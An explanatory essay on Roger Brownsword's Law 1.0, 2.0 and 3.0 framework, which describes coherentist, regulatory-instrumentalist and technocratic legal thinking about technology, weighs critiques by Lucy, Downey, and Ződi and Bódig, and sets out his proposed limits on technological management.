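# Roger Brownsword's Law 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0: three ways of legal thinking about technology

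## What are Law 1.0, Law 2.0 and Law 3.0?

Roger Brownsword is a legal scholar at King's College London and Bournemouth University who writes on contract law, bioethics and the regulation of technology. He argues that lawyers and regulators respond to a new technology in three ways: they fit it into existing legal doctrine (Law 1.0), they write new rules to serve a policy (Law 2.0), or they use technology to prevent the problem (Law 3.0).

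His standard illustration, recounted in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019), is the closure of London Gatwick airport shortly before Christmas 2018. After someone sighted an unauthorised drone near the airfield, the airport suspended all flights as a precaution and stayed shut for two days.

Rules already set exclusion zones around airfields and prohibited flying drones inside them. A lawyer reasoning in the manner of Law 1.0 could apply those rules by asking whether this flight fell within the prohibition, who was responsible and what liability followed.

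By contrast, the British Airline Pilots' Association told reporters that the no-fly zones were too small and the enforcement too weak, according to William Lucy's *Law School 2061*, a review essay on two of Brownsword's books. In early 2019 the government announced new police powers and extended the no-fly zone to three miles. This is an example of Law 2.0 because the government changed a rule that had not achieved its purpose.

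Other people had the Law 3.0 response and wanted a technical answer. Ideally, it would make flying a drone near an airport impossible in practice; failing that, they wanted a device to disable the drone and bring it down. One such answer is geo-fencing, software that keeps a drone out of a mapped area. Lucy reports that by May 2019 the company that runs Britain's air traffic control claimed that most modern, high-end drones had it. He also notes that nobody produced footage of the Gatwick drone and that some people doubt it existed. The example works even if it didn't, since it concerns how people reacted to the report.

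### Two waves of disruption

Brownsword sees two waves of disruption behind these responses. The first began with industrialisation, when new machines and new kinds of business exposed rules that no longer worked, or gaps where no rule existed. In the second, more recent wave, regulators notice that technology can do some of the work they used to leave to rules.

Brownsword's evidence for the first wave starts with criminal law, which traditionally required a guilty mind. In 1933 the American jurist Francis Sayre described a growing number of offences that courts punished without proof of criminal intent, and he connected them with cars, factories and skyscrapers, all of which needed new regulation. Since the mid-nineteenth century, English and American courts had accepted that prosecutors need not prove intent or negligence in some cases, such as when a trader sold adulterated food or a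 business polluted a waterway. Brownsword regards most of these penalties as little more than a tax on business. Sayre saw the offences as part of a move from nineteenth-century individualism towards collective interests. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injury, also moved from liability for fault towards stricter liability, although the law granted some immunities so that young industries could survive.

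Contract law once required that the parties had actually agreed on the terms. This made it difficult for a railway to limit its liability to the many customers who never read their tickets. In *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877), a dispute about a bag left in a station cloakroom, Lord Justice Mellish asked instead whether the company had given reasonable notice of its terms. About a century later, the law was corrected in the other direction to protect buyers of cars, televisions and kitchen appliances from the small print in suppliers' standard terms.

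Sometimes there was no rule to adjust. Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards broke no law when they developed in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which led to the birth of Louise Brown in 1978, but no law expressly authorised the technique either. The Warnock Committee studied the question, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which set ground rules for IVF services and a licensing scheme for research on embryos. For Brownsword the contrast with the railway case is important. In *Parker* a court bent a general doctrine. In 1990 the legislature wrote a scheme for one technology, with a policy in mind. (That judges made several of the earlier changes is one reason to doubt that Law 2.0 simply followed Law 1.0.)

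The second wave starts from the idea that a rule may be the wrong tool. In online privacy, for example, regulators first relied on consent, so a company could lawfully process personal data if the individual agreed. It then became obvious that people were clicking "agree" mechanically and that such consent protected very little. A regulator could respond with a tougher rule, but it could also call for systems that protect privacy by design. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, partly takes the second approach in its article on data protection by design and by default. The British government's Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 combined the two, proposing a statutory duty of care for internet companies and calling for technology to be part of the solution.

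Brownsword concedes that regulating by technology is as old as door locks. Downey (2021), in *Roger Brownsword (2020) Law 3.0*, a broadly favourable review, adds the example of concrete barriers that prevent head-on collisions between lanes of traffic. Brownsword sees the variety and sophistication of the tools as new, along with the prospect of automation that leaves no human in the process to obey or break a rule.

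### Three ways of thinking

Disruption of the rules also disrupted the way lawyers reason, and Brownsword describes the result as three "mind-sets".

Coherentism is the thinking of Law 1.0. Coherentists value the integrity and internal consistency of legal doctrine for its own sake, and are not concerned with whether the law is fit for some regulatory purpose. When a new technology appears, they try hard to fit it into an existing legal category. They ask, for example, whether an e-mail counts as an instantaneous communication, or whether a hobbyist who sells 3D-printed goods through an online platform is a business seller or a consumer. They also want general principles to guide their reasoning. This approach comes naturally to litigators and judges, who must settle disputes under existing law.

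Brownsword's textbook example of a coherentist is Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge who told an early conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no point in teaching the subject. In the version published in 1996, he compared it to a course on "the law of the horse", which he argued would be shallow and would miss the principles that unify the cases. He said students would do better to study property, torts and commercial transactions, and then apply what they had learned to horses or computer networks.

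Brownsword agrees with a fair amount of Easterbrook's view. His advice about teaching may well be efficient, and it trains students in the traditional work of lawyers, which is to work out how general rules apply to new facts. Many lawyers still work this way, asking, for instance, whether judges will treat a smart contract (an agreement that software carries out automatically) as equivalent to an ordinary one. But Easterbrook's prediction was wrong. Courses on internet law are widespread, and legislatures, especially in Europe, have passed dedicated statutes where he expected the general law of property, contract and tort to suffice.

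Brownsword's deeper complaint is that Easterbrook either did not see that technology was disrupting the law or did not think it important. This complaint fits Easterbrook's horse argument better than his paper as a whole. Brownsword notes in a footnote that most of Easterbrook's paper argues for clear rules, for property rights where the law needs them and for institutions that help people to bargain. These proposals are about what the law should achieve, and they sound much more like Law 2.0.

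Law 2.0 thinking is regulatory-instrumentalist. Regulatory-instrumentalists ask whether the law serves specified purposes effectively, not whether doctrine is internally consistent, and they are willing to enact a bespoke statute if that would work better. Ministries and legislatures reason this way. For example, regulatory-instrumentalists expect criminal law to reduce crime and will try something else if it doesn't, whereas coherentists expect it to give wrongdoing its proper response. Brownsword (2025), in *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, cites the GDPR and the EU's AI Act as typical products of this approach, in which the public has its say and lawmakers consider the policy questions and strike a regulatory deal.

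People who think about purposes soon start thinking about risks. Cars and medicines are useful but dangerous, so product liability law allows them to circulate and provides compensation when they injure someone. This is still a rule that operates after the event, but Brownsword thinks it leads easily to inspecting products before they reach anybody, and then to designing the danger out.

Technocratic thinking begins with that last step. When someone says "there needs to be a law against this", the technocrat looks for a technical solution. An example is the American proposal for a seat-belt interlock, which would have immobilised a car whose occupants had not fastened their belts. Although the US Department of Transportation estimated that the interlock would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year, Congress rejected it. In the 1974 debates, opponents saw the car as a private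 space and the interlock as Big Brother.

In *Law, Innovation and Technology*, Brownsword and Han Somsen assign Law 1.0 to the courts and Law 2.0 to the executive and the legislature. They think the Law 3.0 discussion of technical measures should arguably start in the executive and the legislature too, where public bodies could set ground rules. Instead, they describe this conversation as "everywhere and yet, publicly, transparently, and officially, nowhere". Police forces, tax authorities, banks, insurers and technology companies adopt technical measures with no prior public authorisation or debate, which leaves much to designers and technically minded regulators.

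### From a rule to a design

Technological management is Brownsword's term for designing products, places or processes so that people cannot perform an unwanted act, or so that no human takes part in the activity at all. Brownsword sets out five steps by which a regulator comes to use it. Applied to the Gatwick drone, they are as follows.

1. The regulator has a view about what people ought to do. Nobody should fly a drone near an airport.
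2. The regulator could express this view as a rule, such as a three-mile no-fly zone with a penalty for entering it.
3. The regulator uses technological management instead, or directs or encourages somebody else to use it, perhaps the drone manufacturers.
4. The intention is to translate the view into a design that secures the result. The software stops the drone at the boundary.
5. Drone users now find themselves in an environment where the immediate signals concern what they can and cannot do. The judgement about what they ought to do lies somewhere behind the design, and they may never encounter it.

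Brownsword calls a rule normative because it sets out what people ought to do, and a geo-fence non-normative because it determines what they can do. Both belong to the "regulatory environment", his term for all the rules and technical measures, public and private, that steer conduct in a given setting. An airport terminal, for example, has rules about smoking and unattended bags. It also has a built track from check-in through security to boarding, which passengers must in practice follow if they want to catch their plane. The scheme is deliberately minimal, so it applies to a supermarket protecting its trolleys as well as to a ministry, and it leaves open how much debate there was about the original view or the decision to build it into a design.

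Many technical measures stop well short of this. Brownsword illustrates the range with an example about speeding from the criminologist Pat O'Malley. In the softest version, a device warns drivers that they are over the limit. If they ignore it, a more aggressive version sends data to a central registry, including how far above the limit the car was travelling and over what distance. The strictest version disables the vehicle, or imposes the limit by controlling the brakes or accelerator remotely. O'Malley describes this last step as a leap "from perfect detection to perfect prevention".

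On Brownsword's definition, a measure is soft if people can still break the rule, however intrusive the measure is. The registry is therefore soft, even though the car reports its own driver to the authorities and drivers who know this may never speed again. They are still able to speed, and the rule and its penalty are what deter them. A car that cannot exceed the limit is different because it removes the option of speeding, so there is nothing left to deter.

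This explains why Brownsword treats only the hard end as a new paradigm. As long as technology supports rules, technocratic thinking is an offshoot of regulatory-instrumentalism, because the regulator has the same purposes, keeps the rules in place, and has just found a better way to back them up. At the hard end, the regulator stops relying on rules and prevents wrongs instead of punishing them or ordering compensation afterwards. Lucy describes rules as lax, because they leave people room to disobey, and indirect, because they work by influencing how people reason about what to do. Even a perfectly enforced rule allows the harm to happen once. Technological management removes both the laxity and the indirection, which makes it attractive to regulators and is also why Brownsword wants limits on it.

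The boundary can be hard to place. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Brownsword quotes, imagines a smart home that blocks the washing machine for the rest of the day once the household has used a certain amount of energy. The cut-off is technological management if a legislator or government agency designed it and the electricity company implemented it. If the resident programmed it herself, Hildebrandt puts it in the same class as a display that only shows how much energy the house is using. The washing machine does the same thing in both cases, so the classification depends on who controls the setting as well as on what the device does.

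Gatwick is a doubtful case. Brownsword lists it among his examples of technology assisting a rule-based scheme, but his ideal solution would make the drone flight impossible, which puts it at the hard end by his own definition. In his short essay *Law 3.0: A Conversation for the New Decade*, he describes a weaker measure, geo-fencing that makes it "more difficult" for drones to get near airfields.

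### What the name covers, and where it came from

"Law 3.0" can mean either technocratic thinking, as distinct from Law 1.0 and Law 2.0, or the present condition, in which all three coexist. Brownsword and Somsen try to keep the meanings apart by writing "law 3.0" for the conversation about technical solutions and "Law 3.0" for the whole landscape, but the two terms look the same at the start of a sentence.

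In the wide sense, living with Law 3.0 means that courts still apply doctrine and legislatures still make rules, but regulators can now also use technical measures. Few people would dispute that. The claim that technical measures are pushing the rules aside is much bolder, and the wide sense does not support it. Brownsword takes a middle position in his short essay, where he says that the new conversation joins the two older ones and "partially eclipses" them. Even the narrow sense leaves room for rules. Lucy quotes the 2020 book's description of a "two pronged approach", in which regulators keep the rules fit for purpose while also looking for technologies that might supplement or supplant them.

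Brownsword described the three ways of thinking before he numbered them. He put "Three Legal Mind-Sets" in the title of a 2018 article, and in 2019 he wrote about coherentist, regulatory-instrumentalist and technocratic mind-sets. In *Law 3.0*, Brownsword (2020) combined these names with the numbers in a chapter titled "Law 3.0: Coherentist, Regulatory-Instrumentalist, and Technocratic Conversations". The change from "mind-sets" to "conversations" matters because a single lawyer can have a mind-set, whereas a conversation has participants and a venue, so we can ask who is missing from it.

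Brownsword seems to have borrowed the numbering from *Life 3.0* (2017), in which the physicist Max Tegmark sorts forms of life by how much of themselves they can redesign. Life 1.0 can redesign neither its body nor its behaviour, Life 2.0 can redesign its behaviour through learning, and Life 3.0 can redesign both. Döker (2025), in *Roger Brownsword (2024) The Future of Governance*, a review of a later book by Brownsword, reports that the book adapts Tegmark's evolutionary framework to describe how lawyers think. This makes it likely, though not certain, that the 2020 labels also came from Tegmark.

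Peter Wahlgren also uses version numbers in *From Lex Scripta to Law 4.0*. His "Law 1.0" is written law made by an authority, "Law 2.0" is soft law such as standards and codes of conduct, "Law 3.0" is rules embedded in computer systems, and "Law 4.0" is law that can adjust itself. His Law 3.0 overlaps with Brownsword's, but the earlier numbers do not match. For example, a new statute on IVF is Law 2.0 for Brownsword and Law 1.0 for Wahlgren. In Brownsword's scheme, a later version need not make an earlier one obsolete, although version numbers suggest that it does. A judge who has to decide this year whether an automated transaction is a contract will probably still begin with Law 1.0.

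## Did law really develop in these three steps?

Brownsword's two waves put the three modes in chronological order. He writes that coherentism "belongs to the age of the horse", and he traces traditional doctrine to small communities in which horses did the heavy work. Industrialisation then disrupted that doctrine, and the search for technical solutions is more typical of the present century.

Brownsword claims that technology prompted new ways of legal thinking, which arrived in a certain order and took over parts of the law from the old one. He does not claim that each mode replaced the one before. He describes a split within criminal law, tort and contract, where some parts still rest on traditional principles and others depart from them, and he notes that the Supreme Court of Canada recognised such a split in *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978).

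Brownsword's best evidence that lawmakers now care less about coherent doctrine comes from the European Union. The European Commission has managed the single market to achieve stated purposes, such as removing obstacles to shopping and trading across borders. Projects to tidy up doctrine did worse. At the end of 2014 the Commission quietly dropped its proposal for a Common European Sales Law, and about ten years of work on a common framework for contract law seems to have ended with it. Brownsword also quotes the American scholar Edward Rubin, who holds that the modern administrative state now judges law by whether it is effective rather than coherent. This is decent evidence of what lawmakers value now, but it doesn't show when they began to value it.

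### Lucy's clean break

Lucy's *Law School 2061* is half review and half fiction. Lucy reports what legal historians in 2061 "claim to know", but he invents both the historians and the countries they study. Some of these countries followed Brownsword's path, some went back to a simplified Law 1.0, and some gave up rules for technological management. These invented histories are not evidence, but the footnotes mostly cite real works, so a reader can check much of the argument.

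The historians find one clean break where Brownsword sees a gradual transition. The break separates Law 1.0 from what Lucy calls the regulatory paradigm, which was fully formed by the late 1970s. A defining feature of this paradigm is that anything that looks like a social ill counts as a problem, with no further account of what makes it one. Another is that anything that works counts as a solution. The third is that the regulator's job is to fix faults like an engineer, which Lucy compares to the work of a car mechanic or central heating engineer.

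On this view, a new statute and a geo-fence are tools of the same kind, and the distinction between Law 2.0 and Law 3.0 loses most of its importance. Brownsword partly agrees, since he calls the contrast between instrumentalists and technocrats "more subtle" than their contrast with coherentists. He could reply that people can disobey a rule but not a hard technical measure. Lucy and Brownsword can both be right, because Lucy classifies measures by the regulator's attitude, while Brownsword classifies hard measures by what the regulated person can still do.

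Lucy's evidence for the date of the break is thin. He cites large law firms, where lawyers, accountants and business advisers work side by side on privatisations and banking reforms. He also cites a worry that lawyers were becoming mere technicians, which he finds in Anthony Kronman's *The Lost Lawyer* (1993) and in the outrage at lawyers who apparently helped facilitate torture. These things happened, but they would fit a slow spread just as well. Lucy adds that lawyers of the period did not experience the change as a break, which makes his claim harder to test.

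Lucy's evidence from the eighteenth century is stronger. Drawing on the historian David Lieberman, he reports that in 1751 four select committees set out to review the statutes on trade, highways, felonies and the poor. The jurist William Blackstone complained that the statute books had swollen to ten times their former bulk, and Lord Hardwicke that the statutes "confound every man who looks into them". Some acts did not make literal sense, and others conflicted with each other or with themselves. Lucy infers that lawmakers were already pursuing one goal at a time with little thought for the law as a whole, which Brownsword describes as Law 2.0.

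This is the most damaging evidence against the three steps, because 1751 was still in the age of the horse. Industrial machinery can't have been the origin of purposive lawmaking if legislators were already passing so many highway acts. Brownsword could reply that both mind-sets were present early on and that industrialisation changed the balance between them. The people who complained in 1751 did so as coherentists, which would support that reply, but he has not made it. In *Five conversations*, he still writes that the first wave led lawyers to ask "for the first time" whether their rules were fit for purpose. The same article lists Lucy's essay as further reading but does not answer it.

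The evidence is also a problem for Lucy. If lawmakers were already pursuing policy purposes in 1751, something other than purpose must have changed by the 1970s. He would presumably say that the open-endedness was new, since a legislator can pursue a particular goal without thinking that anything can be a problem and anything a solution. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence that eighteenth-century legislators recognised limits on what could count as a problem or a solution.

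### What Law 1.0 can still do

Lucy also thinks that Brownsword undervalues Law 1.0, starting with its generality. Under feudal law, an earl, a serf, a cleric and an alien each had different rights and duties. The law that followed gave everyone the same rules and the same rights, which Lucy regards as a large part of its power to emancipate. In his fiction, this generality is lost. Statutes multiply until lawyers need artificial intelligence to know what the law is, the state starts issuing "micro-legal directives" fitted to each person's circumstances, and protesters call the result Feudalism 2.0. Lucy takes the directives from a real proposal that the legal scholars Casey and Niblett made in 2016.

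The argument is stronger against personalised measures than against technological management in general. A speed limiter in every car treats all drivers alike, arguably more so than a fine that rich drivers can easily afford. But its software could set a different maximum speed for each driver, and no one would have to publish a rule disclosing this. Brownsword does want to apply the ideals of the rule of law to technical measures, as Lucy acknowledges, so he has a basis for an answer. But Lucy complains that he almost completely missed the value of generality itself.

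The second strength is that courts can create law. They extend old doctrines to new settings, as the court did with railway tickets in *Parker*, and sometimes they develop new ones. Lucy's own example, a liability regime for autonomous vehicles, is fictional. He admits that critics think judges who create law are taking a power that belongs to the legislature.

Brownsword's position in *Five conversations* is close to that criticism. He argues that judges typically lack the mandate and the resources to manage a society's move from one technology to another. This is why the political branch has taken over assisted conception, data protection, online platforms and AI. Judges become involved again when someone claims that the new regulation violates a fundamental right. This seems right as a description of who does most of the regulating today, but it doesn't address Lucy's point that legislatures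 also stall and blunder, and that a court has to decide the cases claimants bring to it.

### Barriers and locks

Downey's one criticism of *Law 3.0* is that the idea isn't really new, and his example of concrete barriers between traffic lanes supports a stronger objection than the one he makes. He accepts that the point may be semantic. His concern is partly tactical, because he thinks lawyers who are nervous about technology would accept Law 3.0 more easily if Brownsword presented it as an existing habit that should become more dominant. Brownsword's book itself calls the idea "an old story".

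A barrier keeps drivers from crossing into oncoming traffic, rather than warning them or reporting them to anyone, so it belongs at the hard end of the spectrum, where Brownsword locates the new paradigm. If so, the paradigm is at least as old as the barrier.

Brownsword answers, as he does about door locks, that today's tools are far more varied and sophisticated. A lock protects a target, whereas newer measures can also disable or exclude the would-be wrongdoer. He also thinks technologically managed settings have spread. In 1985 the criminologists Clifford Shearing and Phillip Stenning observed that the vehicles carrying visitors around Disney World also served as barriers. Brownsword says theme parks are no longer a special case, since hotel guests now need a key card to work the lift.

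He supports this claim with examples rather than measurements, but it is hard to doubt. It is also all he needs for his practical argument, because limits on technological management become more urgent as its use spreads. However, it makes the third step a matter of degree, with no clear starting date.

### Can code supersede law?

Ződi and Bódig tell a different history in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 2025). They treat Brownsword, Hildebrandt and Lucy as one school, the "legal theory of code". They agree that control through code, which Brownsword calls technological management, is changing the law in important ways, but they think the school exaggerates how new this kind of control is.

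Ződi and Bódig begin with the idea of a norm, which tells people what others expect of them but leaves them able to refuse. A design that removes that option therefore stops guiding those people, as Brownsword says, but it also moves the guidance to somebody else. In Brownsword's golf cart example, a rule at first penalises players who drive off the path, and later the carts are built so that they cannot leave it. The rule guided the players, but after the redesign the norms guide whoever is responsible for the carts' settings. Ződi and Bódig conclude that regulation is "always normative for some stakeholders and non-normative for others", so it is misleading to call technological management non-normative without saying for whom.

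They acknowledge that Brownsword had noticed the shift towards designers, and his label is accurate for the golfer. But their wording is more useful to a lawyer because it identifies a person who can be held responsible. Lucy has suggested that software acting on data might eventually leave no designer whose decisions matter. They reply that this is hypothetical, but accept that their analysis would fail if no one were responsible for what the technology did to people.

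Their next point is about what the law already contains. Compare a duty not to injure people through carelessness with a duty to install a fire alarm of a certain specification. The first leaves people to work out how to comply, and courts settle the details after something has gone wrong. The second dictates the steps in advance, and the authorities usually want documents to prove that someone took them. Ződi and Bódig call this second type compliance regulation. They trace protective laws from a British factory act of 1802 through American investment rules of 1933 to consumer and environmental law, with a mass expansion of compliance regulation in the 1960s and 1970s. (That is roughly Lucy's date for the regulatory paradigm, but they describe a long build-up.)

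Compliance regulation can become code in a few steps. Detailed duties can be turned into checklists, and checklists into software that helps people comply. A regulator can then make the software compulsory. Once the software prevents every deviation, the duty no longer needs to be stated. Brownsword describes a similar process in which risk management leads to designing the danger out, and the two sides largely agree on this part of the sequence.

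Ződi and Bódig disagree with Brownsword more about causes. They complain that he discusses social and institutional trends only sporadically, which gives the impression that technology alone drives the change. They point instead to pressures on the modern state. Almost every group in a democracy wants some regulation, but governments find it hard to spend money on their own staff. Regulators in technical fields such as energy struggle to keep up with the companies they supervise. A device that protects life better than officials do is also hard to refuse.

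Private companies also matter, especially internet platforms, where code is the default means of control. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to run a complaints procedure and give reasons for their decisions, but it largely lets them decide how much freedom of expression their own rules allow.

The two-wave story is incomplete because the availability of geo-fencing doesn't explain why a government would choose it over more police officers. A shortage of money might explain that choice. Brownsword mentions other strains on law in *Five conversations*, including human self-interest and the growing diversity of modern societies. These help explain why people are dissatisfied with rules, but they do much less to explain why institutions turn to design.

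Ződi and Bódig also find that rules are becoming less general. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", which by their count meant 22 services run by six companies. Regulators negotiate with these firms and keep adjusting the rules to fit them. Lucy's worry about equality before the law therefore also applies to legislation that no technical measure has replaced.

Finally, they call the contrast between Law 1.0 and Law 2.0 "suspect". They argue that lawyers in every field of modern state law can ask both what a rule is for and how it fits with general principles, and that the two questions complement each other. They add that Law 1.0 closely resembles an abstract description of the common law, the judge-made tradition of England and its former colonies. As proof that the contrast is hard to maintain, they note that Brownsword brings coherence back into Law 3.0 as a "new coherentism",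 which requires technical measures, too, to be consistent with basic values.

The last point is weaker than it looks. Brownsword brings coherence back because he fears that pure instrumentalism would reduce every conflict to a balance of interests, giving no special place to human rights or dignity. This is a proposal about how regulators should think, so it is compatible with a history in which many of them stopped thinking that way. The general objection is stronger, because if lawyers routinely ask both questions about the same statute, the two mind-sets are habits of attention and it makes little sense to assign each to a century.

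Ződi and Bódig's answer to the question in their title is close to Brownsword's view. They expect a shifting balance between code and other ways of guiding conduct, but warn that nothing guarantees public authorities will keep that balance reasonable. In *Five conversations*, published less than two weeks before their article, Brownsword expects a "continuing negotiation" between law and technology, with hybrids of the two. He has elsewhere considered technology as a possible "game-ender" for law, but only as a scenario. Ződi and Bódig also set aside his main concern, the risks to freedom and autonomy, to get the concepts right first.

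### From modes of law to governance projects

Brownsword has revised the framing several times since 2020. In *Law, authority, and respect*, Brownsword (2022) counted three waves of disruption instead of two. These waves disrupted law's authority, and the first was associated with cyberspace's challenge to national legal systems. If the number of waves depends on the question being asked, the waves look more like a way of sorting arguments than a chronology.

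In *The Future of Governance* (2024), Brownsword took up the criticism that "Law 3.0 is also a box", which is awkward for someone who urges lawyers to think outside the box of doctrine. According to Döker, he concedes that any way of thinking needs some conceptual structure, but replies that the Law 1.0 box in particular has become inadequate. The concession does little to weaken his position, but the rest of the reply asserts what Lucy denies. One reason Döker reports is that doctrine can no longer keep up with technology. That is a reason to doubt that courts will act quickly, but it has no bearing on whether general rules treat people as equals.

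The larger change is in *Five conversations*. The American scholar Lawrence Lessig popularized the slogan "code is law", and lawyers have argued since about whether code really is law. Brownsword now thinks they needn't. He treats law, ethics, technology, markets, social norms and religion as "governance projects", some of which work through rules, some through design and some through both. He says an earlier book assumed a conventional view of state law for the sake of argument, and he now sees that book as the end of a first phase. The philosopher Seth Lazar had read him as treating government by law as fundamental. Brownsword replies that his new starting point brings him very close to Lazar's position. In *Law, Technology and Governance*, Brownsword (2026) goes further and treats "governance by law" and "governance by regulation" as distinct types of project.

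This answers Downey's objection, because a concrete barrier is a governance project whether or not it is new. It also makes Lucy's argument about a clean break much weaker, because a list of types has no order in time. Brownsword separates law from regulation, which is close to the line Lucy draws, but he still keeps technology apart from both.

Other objections still apply to *Five conversations*. It repeats the two waves, so the problem of 1751 remains. It still classes governance by technology as non-normative, without Ződi and Bódig's qualification about designers and owners, and it treats law and regulation as separate projects, which sharpens the contrast they find suspect. It also does not answer Lucy's objection about equality. Brownsword lists the responsibilities of those who govern, such as acting with integrity and not putting efficiency before legitimacy, but he does not include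 generality. Equality before the law could count as one of a community's fundamental values, but it would then depend on the community having that value, whereas Lucy thinks it is built into governing by general rules.

In *The Evolution of Law, Regulation and Technology*, Brownsword (2027) again describes three phases, but this time in the history of a scholarly discipline, beginning with lawyers' interest in genetics and the internet. This history is much easier to defend, since the discipline is only about forty years old and Brownsword has worked in it for most of that time.

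## When may technology take the place of rules?

When choosing among the three mind-sets, Brownsword rejects coherentism as too slow for a turbulent century. He calls regulatory-instrumentalism "a plausible default", but says regulators should always consider a technical solution. Lucy, in *The Death of Law*, argues that technological management is already the default. Both could be right, because Brownsword is recommending a default rather than describing current practice.

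Brownsword's fear that instrumentalism treats every right as one more interest to weigh applies to his own default. Suppose the police could solve more burglaries by holding everybody's DNA. Someone who asks only what works will give up privacy if it solves enough burglaries, while someone who regards privacy as a right thinks that some gains shouldn't count against it. Technological management makes the problem worse. A court can reconsider a bad rule when someone is prosecuted for breaking it, but it gets fewer such chances when a design makes the act impossible.

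### Three ranked responsibilities

Brownsword complains that regulators treat every principle as open to reasonable dispute and balance rights, interests and policies against one another without ranking them. He proposes three responsibilities, ranked so that a higher one always takes priority over a lower one.

For Brownsword, regulators' highest responsibility is to protect the commons, the conditions that any human community depends on. First, people need to exist, which takes food, water, shelter, a working ecosystem and protection from disease and assault. Second, they need the conditions for agency, which are enough trust and predictability to make plans and enough freedom to choose their own ends and form their own identity. Third, they need the conditions for moral agency, so that they can work out what is right and act on it, whichever moral view they reach. Brownsword uses novels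 to distinguish the first two. In Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, human existence is in danger, whereas in *1984* and *Brave New World* people survive but have lost their agency.

The next condition is respect for a particular community's fundamental values. Since the middle of the twentieth century, many states have expressed these as human rights and human dignity. In interpreting dignity, some stress individual choice and others stress limits on commercialising human life, so they reach different answers about embryos or assisted dying. A community could also define itself by a preference for rules and human officials. Brownsword gives the example of business people who reject self-enforcing contracts because guaranteed performance leaves no room for trust.

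The lowest responsibility is to find an acceptable balance of legitimate interests. Most legal systems, for example, protect internet companies from liability for illegal content until they know about it. A stricter regime might stifle online services, while complete immunity would invite abuse. Brownsword thinks a range of positions between the two is reasonable.

The responsibility to protect the commons binds every regulator everywhere, public or private, while the other two responsibilities vary from place to place. *Law, technology, and society* (Brownsword, 2020) turns the same hierarchy into a "triple licence" that a technology needs before anyone uses it.

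### A city where nobody does wrong

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Brownsword quotes, imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens barely notice them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they can't explain why they act well, why their actions are good or what a good life would be. Brownsword concludes that we can't treat them as moral beings. Because they live under laws rather than machines, Brownsword's objection applies to any regulation that does too much of people's moral thinking for them.

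Suppose a government could install a system that made every crime impossible. The case for it looks overwhelming on a balance of interests, because potential victims gain safety and people lose only the option to do harm. Whether it fits a community's fundamental values depends on the community. One that understands dignity as freely doing the right thing for the right reason would object, while one that prizes security might not. The system fails the test of the commons because it removes moral agency. Nobody can choose not to steal where stealing is impossible, and no gain in safety at a lower level can make up for that loss.

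However, protection from assault also belongs to the commons, so citizens' safety and their moral agency both have top priority. Brownsword does not rank them. He says that one condition of the commons may be "more important" than another, but not which. He does recognise that the two can conflict. If rules can't keep humanity within the planet's ecological limits, he writes, geo-engineering might be the answer, but an intervention that secures human existence might also damage the conditions for agency.

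Brownsword suggests that a community might keep rules and human officials for the core of the criminal law. This would preserve some flexibility where penalties are severe and leave people room to develop and display moral virtue. He admits that the idea may be counter-intuitive, and it is, because a supermarket could make it impossible to take a trolley home while the state would refrain from making serious crimes impossible. Victims would suffer those crimes so that everyone else could develop morally.

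Lucy's reading fits Athens better. He treats agency as something people get better at by practising, like playing the piano, so frequent and automatic use of technological management leaves them less room to practise. On this view, one geo-fence does no damage, but living entirely among geo-fences would. This makes the objection more plausible and harder to apply, because someone would have to track the combined effect of many measures that are each acceptable alone.

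### Eight conditions for technical measures

Brownsword understands the Rule of Law as a bargain in which those in power act only as the authorising rules allow and, in return, citizens respect what they do. He wants the bargain to cover technical measures, since the power to remove people's options may be as dangerous as the power to threaten them, and less obvious. His eight conditions fall into three groups.

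- **What a measure may do.** It must not damage the commons. It must fit the community's fundamental values. Where the community is committed to deliberative democracy, an open and inclusive public debate must consider its risks and benefits.
- **How regulators may use it.** They must keep to the agreed limits. They must not restrict people more than the equivalent rule would. They must not trick or trap anyone.
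- **Who answers for it.** There must be clear lines of accountability when something goes wrong. Public scrutiny must extend to private users of technological management.

The first group repeats the three responsibilities. Those debating a measure need not agree that it is the best available, only that a rational regulator could adopt it in good faith. Brownsword thinks people might insist on an override, so that someone in a driverless car could take control in an emergency. They might also insist that a measure be reversible, especially if it alters people's genes and not just a product.

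The ban on going further than the equivalent rule guards against mission creep. If the law keeps drones three miles from an airport, the software shouldn't keep them five miles away. This condition is stricter than it looks because rules come with excuses. A court or a police officer may excuse a driver for speeding to hospital, but a driver whose car cannot exceed the limit can't speed even in an emergency. If the excuses count as part of the equivalent rule, almost any technology that makes a breach impossible, with no override, restricts more than the rule it replaces.

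Brownsword derives the ban on tricks from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. People should know that technological management is operating, and if they have learned to assume that whatever the system allows is lawful, nobody should punish them for relying on it. For example, a car that normally holds its driver to the speed limit might have an out-of-date map and let her drive at 40 miles an hour where the limit is now 30. If she drove in good faith, she should not be fined.

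Private use matters because companies control many of the settings in which people live and shop. A store that locks its trolleys at the edge of the car park raises few worries. But if it programs its doors to stay shut for certain customers, the public has an interest in knowing whom it excludes and why. Brownsword requires private measures to meet the same general principles as public ones, but he doesn't explain how anyone would find out about them. In Lucy's invented future, some countries require advance disclosure of every technical measure, public or private, and then audit it against the commons and the rule of law. New legislation goes through a similar audit, under the motto "is your law really necessary?"

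### New coherentism and the courts

Applying these conditions requires a different kind of legal reasoning. A traditional coherentist might keep the doctrine of contract consistent while the commons broke down. A new coherentist asks first whether a measure is consistent with the commons, and then whether it is consistent with the community's values and its version of the Rule of Law. Brownsword would have the courts review any technical measure challenged on these grounds. They would also check the procedure, for example whether officials had consulted people who had a legitimate expectation of being consulted. Coherence, long an ideal of private lawyers, would become a matter of constitutional law.

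Brownsword's discussion of privacy shows that the protection an interest receives depends heavily on how a court classifies it. If people need privacy in order to develop and act as agents, it belongs to the commons, and neither an individual nor a majority can reasonably give it up except to protect something more important in the commons. A community may instead make privacy one of its fundamental rights. Or privacy may be an ordinary interest in information, which changes with social habits and which regulators can balance against other interests. The same data-collection scheme could therefore be forbidden everywhere, forbidden in some countries or merely debatable. The ranking can be applied only after somebody has decided which kind of interest privacy is, and most of the disagreement about privacy is over that decision.

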